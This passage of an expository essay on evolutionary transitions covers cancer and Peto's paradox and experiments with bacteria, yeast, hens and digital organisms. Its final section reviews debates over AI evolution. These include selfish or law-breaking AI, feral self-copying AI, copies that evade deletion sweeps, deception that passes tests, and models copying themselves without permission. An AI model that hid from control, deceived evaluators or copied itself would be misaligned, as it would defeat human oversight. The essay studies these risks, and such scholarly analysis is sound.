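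Suppose something forces the group to share its output equally. The fraction y/z becomes 1, and individuals can do better only by making the group more productive. Cooperation is then stable even among unrelated individuals. Repressing only part of the competition can also help a great deal. If the group with a relatedness of 0.25 divides 90% of its output equally and leaves 10% open to competition, the loss falls from 75% to 23% by the same calculation.

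The model assumes that competition is repressed, although in nature some member has to do the repressing and is worse off for it. It does explain why honeybee workers in a colony can cooperate so well even though most are only half-sisters.

### Three measures of a reproducing whole

Godfrey-Smith uses three measures, all matters of degree, to compare how far different collections of parts reproduce as wholes. Bottleneck (B) is high when each new whole starts from one part or very few. Germline (G) is high when only some of the parts can produce new wholes. Integration (I) covers the division of labour, how much the parts depend on one another, and how clearly a boundary separates the whole from its surroundings.

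A human being scores high on bottleneck (B), reproductive specialisation (G) and integration (I), while a herd of buffalo scores low on all three. An oak has a narrow bottleneck and is well integrated, but it scores lower on G because many of its branches can produce acorns. The slug of a slime mould has some division of labour, but it scores low on B because it forms from many separate amoebae.

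The width of the bottleneck is harder to judge in honeybees, because thousands of bees leave in a swarm but, in genetic terms, the new colony starts from one queen and the sperm she has stored. The workers in the swarm soon die, and the queen's later offspring replace them.

High values of B and G distinguish a reproducing whole and also restrict selection among its parts. Integration restricts this selection less directly. Parts that depend heavily on one another have less to gain by reproducing alone, but a cell that depends on its body can still multiply at the body's expense. Policing has no measure of its own, which is a drawback when comparing colonies whose members are not close relatives.

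### Cancer

On the standard evolutionary account, cancer is selection among the cells of one body. A mutation lets a cell divide when it should not, or survive when it should die, and its descendants multiply. One of these descendants then acquires another mutation that gives its line a further advantage. Over many rounds, the cells that divide and spread most effectively replace the others, even though this may kill the body.

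Bertolaso and Dieli (2017), in *Cancer and intercellular cooperation*, accept much of this account but think it gives too much weight to genes. The networks that control cell division often counteract the effect of a single mutation, so the mutant cell may gain no advantage. The surrounding tissue also affects whether it multiplies, and some cancerous cells can return to normal behaviour. But researchers have found cancer-related mutations spreading by selection in healthy tissue. Selection among cells therefore seems to explain cancer only in part.

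Most tumours die with their host, but transmissible cancers, such as the facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, survive by spreading to new hosts. A venereal tumour in dogs arose in a single animal thousands of years ago and still spreads during mating. Its cells descend from that first dog, not from the dogs they now live in. Some clams and other shellfish catch a similar disease from cancer cells in seawater.

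Transmissible cancers are parts that have outlived the body they came from. They are rare because the cells need a route into another body and a way to avoid its immune system. The germline and the single-cell bottleneck do not keep them out, because they do not pass through eggs or sperm.

Workers of the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from southern Africa, can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and one line of clones now parasitises colonies of a neighbouring subspecies. *Reproductive parasitism by worker honey bees suppressed by queens* reports that only 11% of the clones from colonies with a queen had active ovaries, compared with all of those from colonies without one. So a host queen can still keep the ovaries of most of these workers inactive, even though they come from outside her colony.

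### Why size makes suppression harder

The more parts a whole has, the more likely it is that at least one will defect. If each part turns defector with probability p in a given period, independently of the others, the chance of at least one defector among n parts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0001, the chance is 1% for 100 parts, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. For the chance to stay at 1% with 10,000 parts, each part would have to be about a hundred times more reliable. The chance grows with time as it does with size, so for a whole with 100 parts it also reaches 63% after 100 periods.

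A single defector may not do much damage. Policing may remove it, and a cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous. Larger size can even make some conflicts easier to control. Bourke points out that a worker in a large colony has little chance of replacing the queen or dominating her nestmates by force, so she has less to gain from trying. The calculation includes opportunities for defection but leaves out the rewards, which may shrink as an insect colony grows.

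Cancer is a better test of the calculation, because a mutant cell in a large body can multiply much as it would in a small one. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long. In the 1970s, the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that humans should therefore get far more cancer than mice but do not, which became known as Peto's paradox.

Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, uses an approximation in which cancer risk rises in proportion to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, since many cancers need five or six mutations. An elephant weighs roughly 1,300 times as much as a rock hyrax, a much smaller relative, and its longer life should multiply the risk by about another 1,000. Yet about 4.5% of both elephants and hyraxes get cancer. Lynch concludes that elephants must be 13.37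 million times less susceptible than hyraxes, but his inputs multiply to about 1.4 million.

The gene TP53 makes a protein that can stop a cell with damaged DNA from dividing or cause it to die. Humans have one such gene, while elephants have an unusual defence against cancer in the form of 19 extra copies, according to *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, and Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, attribute much of the whales' cancer resistance to better DNA repair.

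Long-lived mammals also seem to accumulate mutations more slowly. *From mice to humans* describes a study of intestinal tissue from 16 species, in which long-lived species gained far fewer mutations per year. The totals at the end of life were similar across species.

### The dispute over Peto's paradox

In 2025, biologists began to argue over whether the paradox exists. In *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed post-mortem records from 263 species of amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, and found more cancer in larger species in all four groups. Earlier studies had mostly compared body size with the percentage of animals in each species that had cancer. Butler and colleagues instead modelled the number of cancers directly, accounting for how many animals pathologists had examined.

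Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, objects that cancer risk increases far too little with body size to remove the paradox. Butler and colleagues found that cancer rises from about 2.5% to about 7% as body mass increases roughly 3,000-fold. If every cell carried the same risk, having 3,000 times as many cells would turn a 2.5% chance of cancer into a near certainty.

Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, make the same objection and add that earlier studies had already found modest increases in cancer with body size. This part of the dispute is mainly about definitions. Butler and colleagues define the paradox as the absence of any link between size and cancer, while their critics define it as a link much weaker than the number of cells predicts. Both sides think large animals have evolved better protection against cancer.

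The size of the link remains uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several of the datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but were less likely to die of cancer. Both estimates were imprecise. Most of the records come from zoos, and it is hard to tell a cancer rate of 10% from zero with fewer than 25 animals from a species. Compton and colleagues cite estimates of malignant cancer ranging from 0.4% to 14.6% even for Asian elephants.

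Researchers also disagree about how rapid changes in body size affect cancer. Butler and colleagues found less cancer than expected in birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size rapidly. They estimate that this history reduces the Asian elephant's expected cancer by 56%, to the level of an animal with a tenth of its mass, such as a tiger. They infer that better defences evolved along with larger bodies. Compton and colleagues reply that the measure of size change does not distinguish growing from shrinking, and that defences might take time to catch up with rapid growth in size.

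In large species such as elephants, selection has had millions of years to remove animals with poor defences against cancer. Breeders have produced very large dogs in far fewer generations than it took elephants to evolve. According to *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis*, cancer is the only cause of death studied so far that becomes more common as the weight of the breed increases. Taller people also have higher rates of cancer. A larger dog or person has more cells at risk without necessarily having better protection.

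## How groups become units that reproduce: the experiments

Bottlenecks, germlines and policing restrain competition inside wholes that already reproduce, but they do not explain how a group starts to reproduce. Natural selection among groups cannot explain it either, because groups that reproduce well can replace those that reproduce badly only if groups already reproduce. As Rainey (2023) points out in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, such an explanation makes group reproduction the cause of its own evolution. Selection among groups also requires that groups differ and that daughter groups resemble their parents, so it cannot explain how those properties began.

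Genes that already have a function in single cells sometimes also help a group reproduce. Rainey argues that where they don't, conditions outside the group can supply what is missing. Researchers have studied both routes with bacteria, yeast, algae, hens and self-copying computer programs. None of these experiments involved AI models.

### Microbial mats on reeds

A scaffold is a set of outside conditions that makes groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups before the groups can do so on their own. Rainey calls this ecological scaffolding when the environment supplies the conditions, and he illustrates it with a pond.

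The pond contains many genetically different microbes that need oxygen and have used up most of it in the water. Oxygen is plentiful at the surface, but cells can grow there only by clinging to one of a few reeds. One cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a floating mat. The mats slowly become heavier and eventually sink.

The reeds stand far enough apart that the mats never merge, so each mat can differ from the others. When a mat sinks, a cell drifting from a surviving mat can settle on the vacant reed and grow a new mat. The surviving mat has then, in effect, reproduced, and the new mat resembles its parent because it grew from one of the parent's cells. The mats therefore meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, although the cells have no inherited ability to build or reproduce a group.

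Selection now acts over two timescales. In a mat, the cells that divide fastest become more common within hours. Mats last much longer, and those that stay afloat have more chances to colonise vacant reeds. Cells that grow slowly because they make a lot of glue may become rarer in their own mat but still spread across the pond, because their mats last longer.

Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2019) developed the idea as a mathematical model in *Ecological scaffolding and the evolution of individuality*. As *Individuality Through Ecology* describes it, cells grow in separate patches of food and die when the food runs out. Occasionally, some cells disperse to unoccupied patches, and patches with more living cells at that moment send out more.

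Suppose each patch starts with one cell and enough food for 1,000 divisions, and dispersal happens after 12 hours. Cells that double every hour run out of food after about ten hours and die before they can disperse. Cells that double every two hours number only 64 at hour 12, but they can still colonise other patches. Slow growth therefore spreads, even though fast-growing cells would outgrow slow-growing ones in any patch that contained both.

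### Red and green bacteria

Rainey also reports a laboratory experiment in which the scaffold was a plastic plate with 96 small wells. The experimenters used the central 60, each holding a community of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in which half the cells glow red and half glow green. An even mixture looks yellow. Every two days, for 35 cycles (70 days), the experimenters discarded 30 communities and started 60 new ones by taking two samples of about 100 cells from each of the other 30.

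In one version the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to yellow, and both kinds of cell survived and the communities stayed yellow. In the other they picked 30 at random, and green cells took over every community because they grow faster than red ones. Even if the ratio of green to red rose by only 20% in each cycle, an even mixture would reach about 590 to 1 after 35 cycles.

Some of the differences between communities arose by chance. A sample of 100 cells from an even mixture will usually contain between 40 and 60 red ones, so two daughters of the same community can differ in colour. This variation allowed the experimenters to select among communities, but it also made inheritance unreliable, because nothing in the communities corrected a sample with too many red or green cells.

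The experimenters supplied the walls, moved the cells and decided which communities reproduced. Rainey predicts that continued selection would favour interactions that hold the ratio steady, such as red cells attaching to green ones. In simulations he cites, such interactions evolved and kept working after the modellers removed the scaffold. The experiment with real bacteria did not test this.

### A life cycle imposed on bacteria

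The same species of bacterium can form mats like those in the pond. In still broth, some cells acquire mutations that make them produce glue. These cells stick together after dividing and form a mat at the surface, where they can get oxygen. But making glue slows a cell's growth, so mutants that stop making it spread through the mat until it collapses.

These smooth cells are defectors, but they could also start new mats if their descendants regain the ability to make glue. Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) therefore tried using the defectors as a primitive germline in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, with glass vials in place of reeds.

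Each generation began with a single sticky cell, which had six days to produce a mat. If the mat was still intact and contained smooth cells, the experimenters moved the smooth cells to a fresh vial, where sticky cells had to reappear within three days. The experimenters then took one colony of the most common sticky type to found the next mat. At first, the changes from sticky to smooth and back depended on chance mutations.

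When the experimenters ran 120 lines without replacing those that failed, all had died out by the sixth generation. Most failed because they did not produce enough smooth cells in time. In the main experiment, they divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population took its place. About five lines in each population failed per generation, so lines that completed the cycle had many chances to multiply. After ten generations, all 15 populations still had living lines.

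The evolved lines left more daughter mats than their ancestors, although each mat contained fewer cells. Bourrat and colleagues later reinterpreted these results. The mats improved mainly because their cells switched more reliably between sticky and smooth forms.

In one line, the researchers found out how the switch worked. A mutation had damaged a DNA repair gene, which made copying errors common in a run of seven identical DNA letters within a gene that controls glue production. Gaining a letter turned production off, and losing it turned production back on. When the researchers restored the repair gene, the line switched more slowly and less reliably. The repair mutation had arisen only once, but descendants of the cell that carried it had taken over all eight lines in that population.

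For comparison, Hammerschmidt and colleagues ran a second version with the same single-cell bottleneck and replacement of failed lines, but passed on only sticky cells. These mats also left more offspring, but they contained more cells, so better growth of individual cells could explain the whole improvement. They also became less likely to produce smooth cells. Selection among lines favoured a developmental cycle only where the experimenters' rules required one for reproduction.

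By the end, the bacteria had evolved part of the life cycle themselves, but the experimenters still had to keep the lines apart, move cells between vials and replace the lines that failed.

### Yeast and algae that form their own clusters

Baker's yeast usually grows as single cells. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), William Ratcliff and colleagues selected yeast for fast sinking by letting it settle each day and transferring only what had reached the bottom to fresh liquid. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days they had taken over all ten populations. The clusters resembled snowflakes, with each new cell still attached to its parent.

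A branch that breaks off a snowflake grows into a new cluster, so nobody had to divide the snowflakes into groups or move seeds between groups. Because the cells in a cluster form a clone, the new cluster resembles its parent. The yeast also evolved higher rates of cell death, which helped the branches separate. Rainey uses this as an example of a gene gaining a new function, because the genes involved already controlled the death of single cells.

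The group later extended the experiment to 600 rounds of selection, and Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported the results in 2023 in *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*. Yeast that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters about 20,000 times larger than those at the start, big enough to see without a microscope. Their cells had become longer and their branches had tangled together, so a cluster no longer came apart when a single connection broke.

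In *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment* (2025), Kai Tong and colleagues also report that the yeast started with two sets of chromosomes and evolved four within 50 days. Laboratory yeast with four sets tends to return to two, but in ten populations the extra sets persisted for another 950 days because they made cells larger and longer, which produced bigger clusters.

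Snowflake yeast clusters form and reproduce without help, but the experimenters still select for size. The doubled genome persisted partly because that selection continued, so its persistence does not show that the yeast would keep every group trait if the selection stopped.

An experiment with single-celled green algae provides more evidence about what happens after selection stops. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, the researchers added a predator to some populations and left others without one. After 50 weekly transfers, or about 750 generations, clusters had evolved in two of the five populations with predators and in none of the others. The researchers then kept strains of the clustered algae for four years without predators, and the strains continued to form clusters. Surviving in a laboratory culture is a milder test than competing directly with single-celled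 algae.

### Hens selected by the cage

Selection on groups can also change animals that do not form reproducing groups. Hens in shared cages may peck one another to death. A breeder who selects the best individual layers can make the pecking worse, because bullying her cagemates may help a hen lay more eggs.

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), the geneticist William Muir selected whole cages instead. He housed the daughters of each cockerel together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, about the same as the 9.1% among unselected hens housed alone, where no other bird could peck them. Annual production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen originally placed in a cage, largely because more hens survived.

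Because Muir selected hens by cage, a hen that harmed her cagemates reduced her own family's chance of being bred. The hens in a cage were relatives, so families could differ in aggression and pass those differences on. Muir's method therefore created selection on groups, but it did not make the cages into reproducing individuals, because Muir chose the breeders and put their daughters into new cages. The hens inherited calmer behaviour but acquired no way to form family groups or reproduce as a cage.

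### Digital organisms

Researchers have also built artificial worlds in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. In experiments by Heather Goldsby and colleagues, each program acted as a cell, and the software gave every group of cells an area of fixed size. A group grew when its cells copied themselves into neighbouring positions in that area. When a group had earned enough resources by doing calculations, the software cleared a randomly chosen area and placed one of the group's cells there to start a new group.

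Group reproduction was thus built into the rules, but the division of labour evolved. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Somatic Cells under the Dirty Work Hypothesis* (2014), Goldsby and colleagues made some useful calculations cause mutations in the cells that performed them. Some cells evolved to do this damaging work while others founded new groups, much like the separation between a body and its germline.

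*Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System* (Moreno and Ofria, 2021) removed the fixed areas. All cells shared one grid, and a cell reproduced by placing a daughter on a neighbouring tile, destroying any cell already there. The parent's program determined whether the daughter stayed in the group or left to found another.

The software still did a lot to help groups form. It tracked which cells belonged together, let them recognise one another, and made old groups lose their ability to regrow and gather resources. In two of the four versions, medium-sized groups also collected resources more efficiently, while in the other two every cell received resources at the same rate.

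Cooperation evolved in all four versions. Cells in the interior of a group, where reproducing would usually destroy another member, reproduced less than those at its edge. Cells also gave more resources to members of their own group than to unrelated neighbours, even when those members were not their immediate relatives. In one strain, new groups started inside old ones and replaced them. When Moreno and Ofria disabled the instructions that produced these internal offspring, the altered strain lost all 20 contests with the original.

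These groups had much more control over their own shape and reproduction than Goldsby's did. But the software always supplied group labels and rules about ageing, so the experiment does not show that the groups could have lasted without them.

### When groups can outlast a scaffold

According to Griesemer and Shavit, Bourrat distinguishes groups that behave like evolutionary individuals only because of their surroundings from groups that have internal mechanisms to keep them behaving that way. The second kind should withstand a change in the environment better. Biologists call the change from external to internal support endogenisation.

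*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models when this can happen. Cells live in patches with limited food. Each time a cell uses a unit of food, it either divides or leaves for an empty patch. In the simplest version, each cell inherits a fixed probability of dividing. The best probability depends on how much food a patch holds, so if the environment changes and later changes back, the trait evolves back too.

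The result is different if cells respond to one another. In a second version, the probability that a cell divides is:

p = θ if it is alone, and p = 1 − θ if other cells are present

θ is an inherited trait with a value between 0 and 1. At 0.5, a cell behaves the same whether or not it is alone. At 1, a cell always divides if it is alone and always leaves if it is not. Up to 50 cells can then leave a patch with 100 units of food, the most possible, because each departure uses one unit for a division and one for leaving.

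In patches with 100 units of food, selection can hold θ at either about 0.41 or 1. Values in between do worse, and about 0.66 does worst. A population that starts at 0.5 therefore evolves towards 0.41 and cannot reach 1, the better solution, through small improvements. In patches with 20 units, this low point disappears and selection carries the population to 1. If the patches later return to 100 units, a population that has already passed 0.66 stays coordinated, but one that has not usually evolves back towards 0.41. A temporary scaffold can thus have a lasting effect, but only if the scaffold stays in place long enough and the new trait is stable without it.

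The model is better evidence that endogenisation is possible than that it is likely in large groups. Removing the scaffold in the model only means enlarging the patches, which never disappear. The coordinated groups contain just one or two cells at a time, and the lasting effect tends to vanish when the model allows many more.

### What outside rules can do

Experimenters used walls, transfers and the choice of which groups reproduced to create selection on groups of bacteria and hens that could not have reproduced as groups by themselves. A replication cap would also be imposed from outside, but in these experiments limiting numbers was not enough to create that selection. Both versions of the red and green experiment had 60 places, and half the communities died in every cycle, but communities stayed yellow only in the version where their survival depended on colour.

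Groups also have to remain different from one another. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, repeated the two-phase life cycle, except that they pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start the second phase in all eight vials. Every mat still began from a single sticky cell. After ten generations, the mats contained more cells than their ancestors but were not significantly better at leaving offspring.

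Pooling meant that descendants of one successful mat could fill all eight vials. Those descendants tended to regain their glue through the same mutation or one in the same gene, so the new mats were nearly alike. Rose and colleagues inferred this from the mats' identical appearance and did not measure their variation directly. With so little difference between groups, the between-group term of the Price equation was small. The pooled cells still competed with one another, which favoured those that multiplied best.

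Differences between groups matter only if they affect which groups reproduce. In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) continued the life cycle of the bacterial line with the genetic switch for ten more generations. In ordinary vials few lines failed, so few were replaced, and the lines' performance declined after the third generation. The researchers think selection within lines had begun to erode the traits that helped the lines survive.

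They also grew the bacteria in vials twice as wide. Counting lines with and without the switch together, 40 of 96 mats collapsed there in the first generation, compared with 3 of 96 in ordinary vials. The lines with the switch did not decline under these harsher conditions, and all those tested ended up fitter than their ancestor. But frequent failure did not always lead to improvement. Lines without the switch showed none overall in ordinary vials, even though they died often and survivors replaced them. The researchers attribute the fate of these lines almost entirely to chance.

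Daughter groups must also resemble their parents. In a thought experiment that follows the same plan as the red and green communities, Rainey imagines a government that assigns people to groups, bans movement and marriage between groups, and splits any group that meets a target to replace one that has failed. The groups would compete and reproduce, but each would contain a mixture of unrelated people, so a daughter group might differ greatly from its parent. Strict rules could make them more alike, but individuals would often gain by breaking those rules. Rainey therefore thinks there is a negligible chance that the groups would ever sustain the arrangement themselves, and an outsider would have to keep enforcing it.

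## Whether AI systems form populations that natural selection can act on

In the experiments with bacteria and hens, people decided which groups reproduced. People also decide which AI systems to copy, at least for now, and the debate about AI evolution is largely about how much this human control matters. The debate rests mostly on argument, with some evidence from experiments with small self-copying programs and from a few with language models. Neither side claims that AI systems already reproduce unsupervised in the outside world.

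### What varies and what AI systems inherit

Copies that run from the same weights with the same instructions do not differ, so selection has nothing to act on, however many copies there are. Developers can introduce differences by training models further, merging two models by combining their weights, or adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Even copies with identical weights can differ in their prompts (their starting instructions), the notes they store as memory, and the programs they can use.

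| What a new system can inherit | How it changes | How it reaches the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training, adapters, merging | A computer copies the file |
| Prompt | A person or a model rewrites it | Someone or something copies the text |
| Memory | The system adds to it while working | Only if someone or something saves it and loads it into the new copy |
| Code and tools | People or AI systems edit them | A computer copies the program |

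AI systems have nothing like the separate germline that keeps changes in an animal's body from reaching its offspring. If one copy writes a useful program while doing a task, a developer can give that program to every later copy. Biologists call the inheritance of improvements acquired during life Lamarckian, and it can make adaptation much faster than relying on chance mutations. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian, Lamarckian and self-directed evolution in a mathematical model. It warns that if developers judge systems by a mistaken standard, more capable systems may arrive sooner at the behaviour that standard favours, without correcting the mistake.

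AI lineages also seem to meet the remaining condition, that differences affect reproduction, since developers build on the models that do well and retire the others. Both sides accept that AI lineages satisfy Lewontin's minimal conditions, which even trivial cases of evolution can meet. They disagree about which traits this selection favours and whether people can keep control of it.

### The argument that competition favours selfish AI

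The recent debate began with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. He argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish because natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

In Hendrycks's account, companies and armed forces adopt whichever systems perform best, because organizations that hold back lose ground to their rivals. They hand over more decisions as the systems improve, and drop human checks that slow things down. Their systems also operate under different constraints. One company might tell its system never to break the law, while another tells it only to avoid getting caught. The second system has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will then copy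 it. Hendrycks concludes that making some AI systems safe is not enough if less careful developers can outcompete those who made them. He accepts that global coordination could limit this competition and so prevent the selection.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends this. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat them both, but the fluke has no plan to reach the animal's liver.

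This definition is very broad. Hendrycks says an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also counts a system as selfish if it helps people develop more intelligent AI that happens to be harder for humans to understand. An obedient program that a company buys to replace its clerks could therefore be selfish under this definition. Competition may well spread such programs, but it does not follow that they will deceive people or resist being switched off.

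The law-breaking system better supports the stronger conclusion, but the outcome depends on enforcement. Suppose breaking a rule earns a company an extra $10,000 each time, and the fine is $200,000. The system that breaks the rule earns more than one that obeys it only if regulators catch it less than 5% of the time.

### The domestication argument

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), a reply to Hendrycks, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so as intelligent planning replaces blind competition. They follow Godfrey-Smith in treating being a Darwinian population as a matter of degree. He also measures the degree to which a collection of parts reproduces as a whole.

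A paper whose abstract appears in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) compares AI development to domestication. According to the abstract, people with foresight select AI systems for traits they want, which could include obedience and a lack of aggression. Even a ruthless market need not favour selfish systems if its customers want docile ones. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* makes the same case using GPT-5, which exists because humans decided to develop and release it, not because GPT-4 competed with other models in the wild. The article adds that companies hurry to update chatbots that behave dangerously.

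Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent AI systems could pose a grave danger to human societies if they went feral, meaning that they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, a paper that took the possibility of feral AI more seriously. In it, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call AI systems evolvable if their components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Eörs Szathmáry co-wrote the 1995 book on the major transitions.

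In their breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from competition in an open environment, and human control erodes. Breeding is already common. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several of the paper's examples. These include Promptbreeder, which improves prompts through repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs that rediscovered some basic ideas of machine learning.

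Evidence about what happens in an ecosystem comes mainly from much simpler programs. In Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray created more than 30 years ago, self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time. Although Ray did not reward them for completing any task, some evolved into parasites, which lacked copying instructions and used their neighbours'. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats then invaded them.

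Ray considered self-copying essential to this result. If a simulator does the copying, its designer must decide in advance what counts as success. Programs that copy themselves can instead find ways to exploit one another that a designer might not have thought of.

Many experiments fall between these extremes. Avida, another artificial world, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for logical calculations. When hosts and parasites evolved together there, they repeatedly evolved more complex functions. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) reports that the tasks in an environment shape how programs copy themselves, and that spontaneous copying changes how programs evolve to solve those tasks. Human-set goals and self-copying can therefore influence evolution at the same time.

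Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without intelligence and without anyone selecting for it, but weaker evidence about large AI models. Tierra's programs were short, could copy themselves from the start and ran on a computer that Ray kept going. An AI system running without human support would have to find computers powerful enough to run it and keep its access to them.

### What a new major transition would mean

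Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition. They see early signs in new forms of heredity, such as adapters and merged models, and in teams of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions to complete a task) that are starting to work as larger units. They also say that AI has not yet crossed two thresholds, self-maintenance and open-ended evolution, because humans still maintain AI systems and limit their deployment.

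The two signs point to different kinds of transition. New forms of heredity fit the broad definition that Szathmáry and Maynard Smith gave in 1995. A team of agents would be a transition in individuality only if it reproduced as a team and its members stopped reproducing on their own. Szathmáry also warns that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans" in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. That would be different from a transition in individuality, because one kind of individual can replace another without any of them joining into a larger whole.

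### Why partial control may not be enough

Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics because the drugs kill the susceptible cells and leave the rest. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect attempt to control self-reproducing AI systems to select, in the same way, for systems that evade control.

Suppose a million copies of such a system are running, and 100 have an inherited ability to hide. A sweep deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that can hide, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 that can hide. The share that can hide rises from 0.01% to about 5%. If both kinds then multiply at the same rate, a second sweep raises it to 96%. Removing every copy would leave nothing to evolve, which is why the researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be absolute.

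In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long reply to the paper, Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate and thinks some will probably appear eventually, by accident or through malice. But he expects an arms race in which neither side wins for good, as with computer viruses. Defenders have faced viruses for decades, including some that alter their own code, without a truly catastrophic outcome.

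The comparison is only partly reassuring. People write new viruses, and other people study them and respond, but a feral AI system that could improve its own methods might change faster than defenders could respond. Boudry accepts that a system that improved too fast for anyone to react would be an existential risk, but he considers this scenario very implausible.

### Are AI systems like farm animals?

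Müller and colleagues think the comparison with domestication is falsely reassuring. Breeders have selected cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape human control. Developers select AI systems for greater cognitive ability, which could help them escape it.

Boudry replies that people have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and the machines now far surpass the best human players without becoming harder to control. His example shows that ability alone does not create a wish to escape. But the objection also concerns the means of escape. Unlike skill at chess, skill at programming or persuasion might help a program deceive people or break into computers.

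The two sides also disagree about whether selection by many different people counts as breeding. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues say this makes AI development more like ecology than farming, because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread, and some of them may select for the ability to evade filters or keep people hooked. Boudry answers that this is still breeding. Thousands of people with varied preferences produced the different breeds of dog, often without planning to. He agrees that malicious users could breed harmful AI, but he attributes the harm to human intentions, as with tobacco companies that make cigarettes more addictive.

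Another disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that repeatedly selects a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to create a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues present it as a step towards the ecosystem scenario, since each agent can also improve the system's ability to write code. Boudry points out that whether an agent has descendants depends largely on how well it does in tests that humans chose. He seems right to call this breeding, although the humans choose only the tests and do not inspect every change that passes them.

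### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry then condensed his case into a commentary for PNAS, as he recounts in *What Does AI Want?*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the paper's estimate of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make three main points in *Reply to Boudry*.

They first argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic". In biology, an organism's phenotype is its observable characteristics, including its behaviour. Testing behaviour can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of revealing this, but ten million uses after release would produce about ten failures.

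Their second point is that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people. A deceptive system might use that leverage to gain new capabilities, including the ability to reproduce with inherited differences. Boudry had argued in his earlier essay that apparent deception mostly reflects how language models continue a story, since a model that learned from human writing will produce deceptive text where it fits the plot. He added that selection works against deception because developers retrain models that behave this way, and he cited improving scores on tests of whether models behave as intended.

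Retraining counters the deception that developers find. If tests miss some deception, the surviving models may include some that deceive undetected, and developers could not tell them from honest models by their high scores. Neither side shows how often this happens.

Müller and colleagues note that current AI systems have copied themselves in tests, in some cases without explicit instructions or permission. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible. For natural selection to follow, the copies would also have to differ, keep running and make further copies, and their differences would have to affect how many copies they made.

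The reply also cites the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle may justify acting early, but it is not evidence that the danger is close.

### Selection when people authorise every copy

The argument depends on whether an inherited difference can change which AI systems multiply without a human choosing that difference. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, an essay by a biologist, sets a stricter test, that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. This test is too strict, because viruses evolve without copying themselves. Likewise, the Price equation measures whether a trait is associated with leaving more descendants, regardless of who or what does the copying.

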